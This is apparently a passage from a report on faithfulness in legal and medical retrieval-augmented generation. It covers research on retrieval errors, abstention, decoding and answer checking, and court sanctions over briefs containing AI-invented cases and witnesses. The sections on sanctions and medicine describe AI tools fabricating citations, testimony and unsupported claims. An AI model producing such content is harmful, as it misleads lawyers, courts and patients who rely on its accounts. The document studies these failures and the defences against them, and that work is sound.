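When the retriever returns the wrong document, that document often lacks the information needed to answer the question, and the model may then supply it from what it learned in training.

This mistake is likely in legal collections because many of their documents are nearly identical. *Towards Reliable Retrieval in RAG Systems for Large Legal Datasets* (Reuter, Lingenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that, for questions about non-disclosure agreements with 362 documents to search, over 95% of retrieved passages came from a document other than the one containing the answer.

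One question was whether an agreement with a company called Evelozcity let the recipient independently develop similar information. The retriever returned the heading of another company's agreement. The clause that answers the question is standard wording and doesn't mention Evelozcity, so once the operator had cut the agreement into passages, nothing in the passage with that clause showed whose agreement it came from.

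The remedy is to have a language model summarize each document in about 150 characters, then put that summary at the start of every passage from the document before building the index. With the summary, which named Evelozcity, the retriever found the right clause. Across four collections of contracts and privacy policies, the summaries roughly halved the share of retrieved passages that came from the wrong document, and they required one model call per document.

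Reuter and colleagues also had two legal experts help design more detailed summaries, covering the parties, duration and exclusions, among other things. These did no better overall. In the Evelozcity case, they led the retriever to the right agreement but to its opening boilerplate, perhaps because the added detail outweighed the passage's own content. Giving most of the weight to keyword matching lowered the average mismatch slightly, from 19.3% to 18.2%, but also lowered the share of the needed text that the retriever found, from 41.8% to 36.6%.

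Even at the better of those two figures, more than half of the needed text was missing on average. The study did not cover statutes or judgments, and it did not generate answers, so it can't show how many unfaithful answers the summaries would prevent. The Evelozcity question also included the agreement's name. A tenant asking about a deposit won't name the statute, so the summaries may help less there.

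### Rules that run across several provisions

The retriever can also find the right statute and still miss part of the rule. *Beyond Case Law* (Chae, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) studied this in South Korean fire-safety law, where an act often leaves the details to a decree, and the decree to a technical standard. In one case, someone asked the fire agency whether an open corridor counts toward the floor area used to decide if a floor is "windowless". The provision on windowless floors resembles the question, so a retriever finds it easily. But that provision takes its definition of floor area from a decree on buildings, whose text has little in common with the question.

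Chae and colleagues raise the score of provisions cited by those that the retriever ranks highly. The increase is smaller if the citing provision cites many others or if many others cite the same provision, since such citations are weak evidence of relevance. On 876 real questions that the agency had answered, the share of relevant provisions among the top ten results rose from 48.7% to 53.3% with one retriever, but only from 53.8% to 54.7% with a stronger one. The method also needs a map of the citations, which the team built from hyperlinks and from references in the text.

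*LabourCrew* (Faria, Moin and colleagues, 2026), a system that answers questions about the Bangladesh Labour Act, uses links for a similar purpose. It stores each proviso (a clause that qualifies a rule) as a separate passage permanently linked to its rule. The precision of the first search was 0.52 when the system matched meanings only, 0.74 when it also followed links, and 0.78 with the complete retriever.

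Links don't help if they lead to a version of the law that was not in force on the relevant date. When Prior and colleagues limited the search to the correct versions, it made no significant difference whether the system searched by meaning or worked through the table of contents.

### When the passages don't contain the answer

Every retriever sometimes misses needed information, so a system also has to recognize when it should not answer. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call a context sufficient if someone could construct a plausible answer to the question from the information in it. A sufficient context can still be wrong, and one can apply the test without knowing the right answer. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to answer which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. It becomes sufficient if the text adds that Ali took a train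 from Paris to Marseille.

A language model can apply the test fairly well. Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 difficult examples. But when the context was insufficient, the models that wrote answers in this study, all from 2024 or earlier, often gave wrong answers instead of declining. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to answer 84% of the questions without retrieved text and 52% with it, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 19%. Some of that fall is desirable, since the models also answered more questions correctly with retrieved text.

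A model that refused to answer whenever the context was insufficient would depart from its documents less often, but it would also withhold many correct answers. The leading models answered 35% to 62% of such questions correctly. Some of these answers were lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions, and others combined a fragment of the context with something the model remembered, so they were correct without being faithful to the context.

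Joren and colleagues therefore combined the sufficiency label with the model's own estimate of its chance of being right, and had the system refuse to answer when the combined score fell below a threshold. The share of correct answers among the questions it still answered rose by 2% to 10%. The operator can raise the threshold to reduce errors further, but the system then answers fewer questions.

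Chae and colleagues tested whether models decline to answer when the legal text they are given is insufficient. They had GPT-4o write multiple-choice questions that a reader could answer only by combining two linked provisions, and kept 3,395 of them. They then withheld the second provision and offered "cannot be determined" as an option, which was now the only correct answer. The table shows how often each model chose it.

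| Model | Both provisions | Second provision withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Exaone 3.5 7.8B | 82% | 52% |
| HyperClovaX 14B | 84% | 43% |
| Qwen3 8B | 79% | 51% |
| Qwen3 32B | 86% | 54% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 72% |

Qwen3 32B performed best when it had all the information it needed, but when information was missing, it gave an unsupported answer almost half the time. A test that always supplies the right documents would not reveal this. GPT-4o may have had an advantage because it wrote the questions, and newer models may do better.

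Some of the answers counted as failures were probably true. Without any documents, the models chose the right option on 56% to 67% of the questions, whether from training or by guessing.

Telling a model to refuse helps in some cases. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) cites experiments on small models in which an explicit instruction worked well when the evidence was missing but not when it was misleading. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) uses a passage in which the researchers replaced the correct answer with a plausible false one, and counts declining to answer as the correct response. This requires more than faithfulness, since the model may be able to detect the error only from its own memory.

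Many questions call for a partial refusal. If the tenant asks when the deposit is due and what happens if the landlord is late, the original passage answers only the first part, so the system should give the deadline and add that the passage mentions no penalty. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* points out that earlier evaluations give one score to the whole answer, so they can't show whether a model refused to answer the right part.

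In law, the missing information may be a fact about the case. *Learning When Not to Decide* (2026) observes that a model can retrieve the correct legal standard for "willful misconduct" and still issue a decision without enough evidence to apply it. The model should instead gather more facts, as a human adjudicator would have to. However, the paper cites a test on simulated medical consultations in which models performed 11% worse when prompted to ask questions than when they made a diagnosis at once.

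### When memory overrides the passage

Suppose the retriever finds the amended deposit section, which gives the landlord 21 days, but the model writes 30 days because it learned that figure in training. Context-aware decoding, a technique proposed in 2023, is meant to prevent this by changing how the model chooses each word.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every candidate token a score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. The higher the logit, the more likely the token. Context-aware decoding computes the logits twice, once with the retrieved passages in the prompt and once without them, and combines the two:

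score = (1 + *a*) × logit with context − *a* × logit without context

This is the same as taking the logit with context and adding *a* times the amount by which the context raised it. If *a* is 0, the model writes as usual. A larger *a* favors tokens that the passages made more likely and penalizes those that the model would have scored highly without them.

In the invented example below, the amended section also gives the tenant 14 days to dispute a deduction. The model is about to state the landlord's deadline in its answer, and for simplicity it can choose from only three numbers.

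| Next token | Logit without context | Logit with context | Probability, *a* = 0 | Probability, *a* = 0.5 | Probability, *a* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 53% | 18% | 3% |
| 21 | 1.0 | 2.6 | 35% | 44% | 30% |
| 14 | −2.0 | 1.5 | 12% | 38% | 67% |

With ordinary decoding, the outdated 30 is the most likely choice even though the passage is in the prompt. With *a* at 0.5, the correct 21 overtakes it, scoring 1.5 × 2.6 − 0.5 × 1.0 = 3.4 against 2.5 for 30. With *a* at 1, the model will probably write 14, which is the deadline for something else. That number is in the passage and would be very unlikely without it, so it gains the most from the subtraction.

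The technique therefore needs a well-chosen *a*, and it doesn't distinguish relevant numbers from irrelevant ones. It also roughly doubles the computation per token and requires access to the logits, which companies that sell the use of a model seldom provide in full. If the index is out of date, the technique pushes the model from a correct memory toward the old rule.

Filice and colleagues tested a cruder comparison of the same kind. Their method generates one answer with the passages and one without, then compares the model's confidence in each to judge whether the first is faithful. Across six models, it did no better than assuming every answer was faithful.

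### Training models to prefer supported answers

Developers can also use training to try to change which answers a model tends to give. A common method uses a reward model, which scores answers so that training can favor those with higher scores. Most reward models learn from general judgments of helpfulness and fluency, and an unsupported answer can score well on both. Rewarding only correct answers also did little to improve the citations of the search agents that Khan and Bhuyan tested.

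In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) built training data for a legal reward model from the 100 questions on Victorian criminal law in *Legal RAG Bench*. They paired each question with six sets of ten passages, and three of the six sets contained the passage with the answer. Four models answered every question with every set, and another model labeled the resulting 2,400 answers.

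The researchers then compared the answers in pairs. If the passages didn't contain the answer, they ranked a refusal above any attempt to answer. If the passages did contain it, they ranked an attempt above a refusal and preferred the more faithful of two attempts. They used correctness only to decide between equally faithful answers, and considered completeness last. Training on these pairs therefore favors a fully supported answer that is wrong over a correct one that adds an unsupported detail.

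Before training, Ministral 8B picked the better answer in 59.3% of the test pairs, where guessing would get 50%. After training on legal and general examples, it picked the better one in 84.9%. Most of the gain came from rewriting refusals and rejected answers to similar lengths, which raised accuracy from 66.0% to 84.9%. Refusals tend to be much shorter than unsupported answers, so a model may choose by length instead of by whether the sources support the answer.

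Some of what the model learned carried over to American law. On yes-or-no questions about state housing statutes, its accuracy rose from 54.2% to 70.4%. Before training, it answered "yes" almost every time, so it was right on all the questions where the answer was yes and on 0.3% of the others. After training, it was right on 60.7% of the yes questions and 74.2% of the others, so it improved overall but got many of the yes questions wrong. On bar exam questions, accuracy rose by 4.3 points, a gain small enough to be due to chance.

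These figures show that a model can learn to recognize a supported answer. Franzone and colleagues did not test whether the trained models, or others trained with their scores, write more faithful answers.

Other kinds of training can have no effect or make the problem worse. When Joren and colleagues trained models on examples with the answer "I don't know", the models still hallucinated more often than they refused. Chae and colleagues gave two Qwen3 models further training on legal text. The models became more accurate when they had both provisions or neither, but they refused less often when one was missing, apparently because they knew more law with which to fill the gap. A publisher that adapts a model to legal language should therefore retest its refusals afterward.

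### Checking the answer after the model writes it

A model can have the right passage in its prompt and mostly follow it, but still misread a verb or add an explanation the passage doesn't contain. Testing the passages can't detect these errors, because they arise when the model writes the answer.

Filice and colleagues compared ways for a system to predict whether its own answer is faithful, so that it can fall back on something else when the answer is unfaithful. In their scoring, a system loses recall if it rejects a good answer or writes a bad one when a good one was possible.

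They tested six models on three sets of questions, one of them biomedical. The table shows F1 scores, out of 100, for three ways of deciding which answers to accept. In all three, the model reasoned about the passages before answering.

| Model | Model may reply "don't know" | Passages judged before answering | Answer checked afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 3B | 54.7 | 56.9 | 59.0 |
| Falcon 3 3B | 60.6 | 61.8 | 63.7 |
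| Llama 3 8B | 63.8 | 62.8 | 64.5 |
| Falcon 3 10B | 66.8 | 67.4 | 67.6 |
| Llama 3 70B | 69.4 | 70.2 | 70.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 72.3 | 68.3 | 72.5 |

Checking answers afterward did best with every model, but it beat the next best method by no more than about two points, and by only 0.2 with the largest model. The reported results also use the best threshold for each method that has one, which slightly favors those methods over simply telling the model to say "don't know". For a large model, that instruction may be nearly as good as checking afterward. But the operator can't adjust it, whereas a law firm could set a checker to accept only the answers with the strongest support.

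Checking the answer afterward also worked better than Joren and colleagues' method for deciding when to refuse. With Llama 3 8B on ordinary search questions, accuracy averaged over all possible refusal rates was 67.3% using the model's confidence alone, 70.1% when the system also judged the passages, and 74.3% when it checked the answer instead of the passages.

The fallback used when an answer fails the check matters as much as the check itself. One option is to have the model answer again from memory. On the biomedical questions, only half of which could be answered from the passages, this raised accuracy by 8.1% for Qwen 2.5 72B and 10.4% for Llama 3 70B, but hardly at all for the Falcon models. It made little difference on the other two sets, where the passages usually contained the answer. In law, this fallback would replace a weakly supported claim with an unsupported one, so it makes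 sense only if the reader can see the change.

A second option is to pass rejected answers to a larger model. A small, cheap model then handles most questions, and the operator pays for the larger one only when an answer fails the check. A third is to return "I don't know".

All the questions had short factual answers, each contained in a single passage. A legal answer may have 20 claims, only some of them supported, and the reader can't tell from a single yes or no which ones to trust.

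Checking answers against long documents is also difficult while a user is waiting. *Fast and Faithful* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) reports from a working system that large models can do it, but are too slow and expensive. Small classifiers are fast, but they can read only so much text at once and often miss evidence in the part that was cut off, which in a statute may well contain the exception.

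### Dropping claims to keep errors below a limit

Scoring each claim lets a system delete only the doubtful ones, but the operator must choose the minimum score for keeping a claim. Conformal filtering, which Faria and colleagues trace to 2024 work by Mohri and Hashimoto, sets this threshold so that the error rate stays below a chosen limit.

The operator collects a set of claims from the system, called the calibration set, and has an expert label each as faithful or not. Each claim also has a score. If there are *n* claims, and *R*(*t*) is the share of them that are unfaithful but still score at least *t*, the operator picks the lowest threshold *t* for which

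*n*/(*n* + 1) × *R*(*t*) + 1/(*n* + 1) ≤ α

where α is the highest acceptable rate of error. The term 1/(*n* + 1) is a safety margin, which shrinks as the calibration set grows. With 99 claims and a limit of 10%, at most 9 unfaithful ones may pass. With only 9 claims, none may.

The expected rate at which unfaithful claims get through then stays at or below α on new claims. This holds even if the score is a poor guide to faithfulness, though a poor score raises the threshold and so removes more true claims. The guarantee does require new claims to resemble the calibration set, as if someone had drawn both at random from the same pool. If the legislature rewrites the statute, or tenants start using a tool that the operator calibrated on lawyers' questions, the limit may no longer hold. The limit also applies only to the average, so the rate can be well above α on hard questions and below it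 on easy ones.

LabourCrew applies this to labor law. One model argues for the worker and another for the employer. Neither can run its own searches, and both may cite only provisions the system has already retrieved. Letting them search freely raised the share of unsupported claims from 1.2% to 6.4%.

The software then gives each claim a trust score between 0 and 1. The share of cited provisions that are among those retrieved has the largest weight, 35%. The share of quotations that match the provision word for word has a weight of 25%. The rest of the score depends on how the system found the provisions and on the model's stated confidence.

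This score doesn't measure whether the quoted words support the claim. If a model quoted "the landlord may deduct the cost of damage" exactly and concluded that the landlord must do so, the claim would get full marks for its citation and quotation. A separate model checks for missing provisions and contradictions, but its verdict doesn't change the score.

The threshold still worked in the test, letting unfaithful claims through at a rate of 8.1%, below the limit of 10%. The rate was 14.7% when a language model decided directly which claims to accept. The calibration and test questions came from the same collection, so they easily met the condition that they resemble each other. Faria and colleagues acknowledge that they have not verified this condition for questions from real users. The 8.1% must measure something different from the 1.2% of claims that they report as unsupported.

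The system accepted 87.6% of the claims and took about 24 seconds per question. It released an answer to 99% of the 500 questions, but it needed to accept only one claim to release an answer, so this figure doesn't measure how complete the answers were. Two evaluators who rated a sample gave completeness the lowest of six scores, though still 4.5 out of 5.

### What a filter takes out

All these methods reduce the number of answers, shorten them or remove true claims, and the loss can be large when the original system is already good. The decision models that Hobbs and Hinson tested accepted about 89% of supported claims and caught about 67% of unsupported ones. Suppose one of these models checks an answer with 19 supported claims and one unsupported claim, and the system deletes whatever the model rejects. The system will delete the unsupported claim about two times out of three, but on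 average it will also delete about two of the supported claims.

Deleting a claim can make the rest of an answer misleading. If the filter removes the sentence saying that the landlord may not deduct the cost of ordinary wear, but keeps the one saying that the landlord may deduct the cost of damage, every remaining claim has support, but the tenant may pay for repainting that the landlord should have covered. It would be safer to keep or drop a rule and its exceptions together.

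### When a court may not use outside knowledge

In litigation, a generated answer may have to leave out a true claim. *RAG System for Supporting Japanese Litigation Procedures* (Ishihara, Keyaki and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system, not yet built, that would take over some of the work of the doctors who advise Japanese judges in medical cases. Japanese judges decide civil cases on the claims and evidence the parties submit, and may not simply rely on private knowledge. The parties must have a chance to contest any expert knowledge the court uses.

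The first requirement is therefore that the retriever search only sources that the medical community has critically examined, and both parties would have equal access to them. The second is that every answer must come from the retrieved text. A claim from the model's memory would be unacceptable even if true, because the parties never had a chance to challenge its source.

Third, the sources must date from the right time, which depends on the issue. Whether a doctor was negligent depends on medical knowledge at the time of the treatment, but whether the treatment caused the harm depends on the latest knowledge available when the oral proceedings close. So one case may need an old textbook for the first issue and a new one for the second.

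The second requirement is the hardest to enforce, because checking whether the retrieved text supports a claim can't show whether the model took the claim from that text or from memory. Ishihara and colleagues propose tracing each claim to its origin but acknowledge that this is complicated because the retrieved text competes with what the model learned in training.

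## What does an unsupported claim cost in law and in medicine?

If the tenant sues the landlord for double the deposit, the judge will ask which law provides for it. A legal rule binds people because a legislature enacted it or a court with the authority to do so established it. A tenant who can't identify the statute or judgment has not shown that the rule exists, even if it does.

The landlord's lawyer also has a reason to check whatever the tenant cites, and the judge may check it too. Few other people who use generated answers have readers who are paid to find the mistakes.

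### What a signature certifies

Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who files a document in a US federal trial court, with or without a lawyer, certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry and that their legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it. Courts ask what was reasonable at the time of signing, as the judge explained in *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a June 2026 sanctions order from the Northern District of Mississippi. An honest belief that the citations were real is therefore no defense.

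Appeals courts have similar rules. In the Ninth Circuit's *LNU v. Blanche* (2026), three judges suspended two California immigration lawyers over briefs with false citations and explained lawyers' duties to the court. Lawyers may use generative AI for research and drafting, but they break the rules when they sign and file false citations, generally regardless of whether a machine or a person made the mistake.

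The judges drew most of these duties from California's rules of professional conduct. The duties of competence and diligence require a lawyer to read every authority in a brief and confirm that it supports the argument. The duty of candor forbids knowingly false statements to the court and requires lawyers to correct any they have already made. A lawyer who discovers a generated falsehood in a brief must immediately tell the court and the other side what was false and how it got there.

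Official guidance also makes filers responsible for checking what they submit. In December 2025, the Ninth Circuit's advisory committee noted that anyone who signs a filing attests to having reviewed it, whoever or whatever drafted it. California's state bar advised that weeding out false results is not enough and that lawyers can't delegate their professional judgment to AI. Florida now requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and that the citations are accurate, according to the UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

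Delegating work does little to excuse a lawyer who fails to check it. The two immigration lawyers had left the legal arguments to law graduates without licenses and did not normally check the graduates' citations. The firm's ban on AI did not help the lawyers. Bloomberg Government's *Lawyer in AI Misuse Case Fined Over Subordinate Supervision* (2026) describes a rarer case, in which a federal magistrate judge fined a California lawyer $1,001 mainly for failing to supervise a colleague who had filed invented citations.

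Courts have differed in how they treat local counsel, the lawyers who join a case because the main lawyer comes from another state. The Mississippi judge fined two of them for not checking briefs that carried their signatures. In Delaware, a magistrate judge sanctioned two lawyers but spared the local one, who had received the brief at the last minute and took responsibility anyway, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*.

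The Arizona Court of Appeals held that a lack of bad intent doesn't excuse invented citations, according to News From The States.

### Invented cases and misused ones

The opening brief in *LNU v. Blanche* cited two nonexistent cases, "Eduardo v. Garland" and "Lay v. Holder." Anyone who looked them up in a case database would have discovered this, but the government's lawyers did not mention it in their answering brief. Evidently, opposing lawyers do not always check citations, even though they have an incentive to.

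The immigration lawyers later called the two invented citations typographical errors and asked to replace them with *Udo v. Garland* and *Lai v. Holder*. These are real cases and would pass a lookup, but the new citations were misgrounded because the cases don't support the argument. The brief had cited "Eduardo" to support the claim that reports on conditions in a country can corroborate an asylum seeker's fear of persecution. *Udo* mentions such reports only once, to note that those in an earlier case had little value as evidence.

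Their reply brief cited another real case, *Singh v. Gonzales*, for a rule about minor translation errors in testimony, but that case concerns a request to reopen proceedings after the deadline.

The Ninth Circuit adopted Magesh and colleagues' broad definition of hallucination, which covers both kinds of error. It also warned that misused real authorities may prove more dangerous in the long run than invented ones because they are easier to miss.

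The order contains an example. It cites Magesh and colleagues for hallucination rates of 17% for Westlaw and 33% for Lexis, but the study found the reverse. It also calls the test questions representative, although the researchers deliberately chose difficult ones. Nothing in the decision depended on these figures. But the study is real and includes both numbers, so checking only that the study exists and that the numbers appear in it would not reveal the error.

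### Correct law with a false citation

In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a dispute over legal fees, lawyers on both sides cited cases that don't exist, six in all. Kathryn Williams, who drafted the briefs containing four of them, emphasized that those briefs had stated the law correctly. The Northern District of Mississippi did not count this in her favor. It adopted another federal court's description of such an outcome as a "stroke of pure luck." That court had reasoned that a lighter penalty would tempt lawyers who already feel sure of the law to use AI without checking its output.

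The Ninth Circuit was equally strict about a quotation that the immigration lawyers attributed to the wrong case. The quoted sentence does appear in another decision, but the judges replied that this showed only that the lawyers could have cited it correctly.

If a model invents a case to support the true claim that a late landlord owes double, the lawyer who files that citation faces sanctions, even though citing the penalty section would have established the claim.

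### Which tools the lawyers used

Many of these cases provide little evidence about RAG, because a chatbot that invents a case without searching has no retrieved documents to be unfaithful to. Some cases do involve research tools. The UNC Law Library cites *United States v. Farris*, a 2026 Sixth Circuit decision, when noting that tools with retrieval also hallucinate.

In the Mississippi case, Kathleen Wilson, who represented the plaintiff, had used First Drafts, a program that drafts legal documents. Williams had used a research tool whose name the court never learned. Williams said its designer had built it for the states where her firm usually practiced, and that she generally practiced in Texas, Louisiana and Florida. She later said the tool covered the region, including Mississippi, but the judge didn't believe her. If the tool searched a database, the database may have held no Mississippi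 decisions, leading the model to make some up.

The New Mexico case is closer to a test of faithfulness because the lawyer said he had supplied the source. Stephen Aarons was appealing a client's murder conviction. He told the state's supreme court that he had given ChatGPT a computer-generated transcript and other case materials and expected "a bulletproof summary," according to *Lawyer cites fake witnesses in murder case and blames ChatGPT*, a Reuters story on KSL.

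The resulting brief contained testimony from four invented witnesses, two of them police officers. Bot Mutiny's *New Mexico Supreme Court Holds Lawyer in Contempt Over ChatGPT Brief* (2026), which draws on the court's order in *State v. Sandoval*, adds that the brief attributed false testimony to three other people and misrepresented two of the court's decisions. Someone with a list of witnesses could have spotted the invented ones in minutes, but would have had to read the transcript and the decisions to find the other errors.

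It isn't clear why ChatGPT departed so far from the transcript. The transcript may have been too long for the model to process at once, or may have contained errors. Either way, giving ChatGPT the transcript did not ensure a faithful summary.

Judges have made similar mistakes. In October 2026, the Fifth Circuit vacated an injunction against a Mississippi law restricting diversity programs in public schools and colleges, and ordered the case reassigned to another judge. *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties* (Robinson, 2026) reports that the first judge's orders had cited fabricated parties and quotations and a nonexistent case. Law360's *'Grave Errors'* reports that the appeals court blamed careless use of AI tools.

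### Who pays

The table compares the consequences for lawyers and clients in four cases from 2026. The ABA Journal's *Attorneys' lack of candor over AI errors leads to stricter sanctions* reports the penalties in *LNU v. Blanche*. In the Massachusetts case, an insurance dispute, a California lawyer relied on "inaccurate and fictitious" citations and holdings in three filings, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*.

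| Case | Lawyers | Clients |
|---|---|---|
| *LNU v. Blanche* | $2,500 each, a six-month suspension from the court and two years of disclosing AI use | Had already won their petition |
| *Withers v. City of Aberdeen* | Fines of $1,000 to $3,500, removal of all four from the case and a two-year ban from the court for two of them | Both sides lost their lawyers and their trial date |
| *State v. Sandoval* | $5,000, a finding of contempt, a disciplinary referral and a ban from the court while that is pending | The court struck all the briefs and appointed a public defender |
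| Massachusetts insurance dispute | Removal from the case and up to $10,000 of the other side's legal costs | The plaintiffs lost their lawyer |

The fines are small compared with the other losses. Oscar Sandoval, who is appealing a life sentence, now has to wait for a new lawyer to write a new brief. The client in such a case may not know what went wrong, since Aarons admitted that he had not told Sandoval about the false material.

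One of the immigration lawyers told the judges three times that nobody had used AI, then conceded minutes later that it was possible. The Ninth Circuit indicated that it might have imposed lighter sanctions if the lawyers had admitted the truth when they first corrected the brief.

Embarrassment doesn't reliably change behavior. Wilson apologized to the Mississippi judge in January 2026, but in a Louisiana bankruptcy court that March, she filed two documents citing nonexistent cases and statutes.

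### How many cases there are

The usual count of these cases comes from a public database that Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, maintains. On October 10, 2026, it listed 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to Vaquill (2026). The law firm Steptoe had put the total at just over 1,600 in a summary of the two June orders.

Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* database covers legal decisions in cases where generative AI produced hallucinated content. Most involve fake citations, but some involve other kinds of generated argument. The database excludes ordinary uses of AI and fake citations with other causes, and deciding what to include takes some judgment.

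This figure counts decisions and can't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepare with AI. Part of the growth may come from judges looking harder or from Charlotin finding older cases. The count probably also underrepresents filings that misuse real cases, since those errors are harder to catch than invented cases and easier to mistake for poor human reasoning. It is therefore a particularly weak guide to retrieval systems, whose typical error is to misread or misapply a real document.

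### What checking costs

A lawyer who writes a brief from cases they have read has already done most of the checking. If a tool generates the brief, the lawyer has to read the cases afterward, which uses up some of the time the tool saved.

The Canadian benchmark gives a rough idea of the time involved. Zhao and colleagues report that law students and a paralegal needed two to three hours to write reference answers to a batch of eight questions, or about 15 to 23 minutes each. Checking whether retrieved documents were relevant took over an hour per question.

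That comparison exaggerates the burden. The eight questions in a batch were variations on one scenario, so the experts could reuse their research. The check also covered documents from four retrieval systems, while a lawyer would normally use one. A quarter of an hour per system is closer to the time it took to write an answer. But a lawyer must also check whether each claim follows from the documents.

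Suppose a generated brief cites 20 cases and each takes ten minutes to read. Checking them takes three hours and 20 minutes, so the tool saves time only if it shortens the rest of the work by more than that. Making the tool more accurate mainly reduces the time needed to replace bad citations. It hardly reduces the checking time, because even if only one citation in a hundred is bad, the lawyer doesn't know which one and must read all 20.

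Linking each claim to the relevant passage helps, but readers still need to read beyond that passage. In *Byrd v. State*, the passage describing the Missouri camping law was accurate, but the court went on to strike the law down.

### Do the tools still help?

*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial in which law students completed six legal tasks with Vincent AI, a research tool that uses retrieval, with OpenAI's o1-preview, or with no AI. Both tools improved the quality of the work overall. Productivity rose significantly on five of the six tasks, by about 38% to 115% with Vincent AI and 34% to 140% with o1-preview.

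Students who used Vincent AI, which relies on retrieval, produced work with roughly as many hallucinations as students working without AI. Work done with o1-preview contained somewhat more. This is evidence that retrieval can reduce the risk of hallucination while keeping most of the benefit of AI.

However, the participants were students doing set exercises, with no client or judge to answer to. A practicing lawyer who reads every cited case in full might gain less from the tools. Both tools have since changed or been replaced. The trial gives good reason to use such tools to find cases and produce first drafts, but it doesn't show that a lawyer can skip reading the cases.

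### Medicine

Language models' medical answers often cite sources that don't support them. In *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) present SourceCheckup, a system that splits an answer into statements and has a language model compare each with the cited pages. They used it to evaluate seven models on 800 medical questions and about 58,000 pairs of statements and sources.

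Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of responses were not fully supported by their sources. Even for GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements were unsupported, and nearly half of the responses contained at least one unsupported statement. If each statement had independently had a 30% chance of being unsupported, a response with two statements would have had a 51% chance of containing at least one, and longer responses a higher chance. The unsupported statements must therefore have been concentrated in some of the responses.

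The checking model agreed with a panel of doctors 88% of the time, so these rates are approximate. The tested models are also old, and some of the unsupported statements may have been true.

Changing medical guidelines create the same problem as changing statutes. In the tests by Ahmed and colleagues, superseded medical advice misled even a strong model. Omissions matter in both fields too, since leaving out a drug interaction can do as much harm as leaving out a legal exception.

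A statute creates the rule it states, so an answer that accurately reports the statute in force also accurately reports what the legislature enacted. A medical guideline, by contrast, is a judgment about evidence, so an answer can follow a current, applicable guideline and still be wrong about whether a drug works. The consequences of a false citation also differ. A lawyer who cites an invented case may be fined even if the stated rule is correct, whereas citing a nonexistent study does not harm a patient who takes the right dose.

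Medicine also lacks an opposing party who reads the sources and a judge who publishes the mistakes. A doctor using an AI tool during a consultation may have only minutes to check a reference, and a patient at home may not know how to. If the advice does harm, the patient may blame the illness. A list of court decisions like Charlotin's would miss most medical errors of this kind, so researchers have to look for them by checking answers against their sources, as SourceCheckup does.
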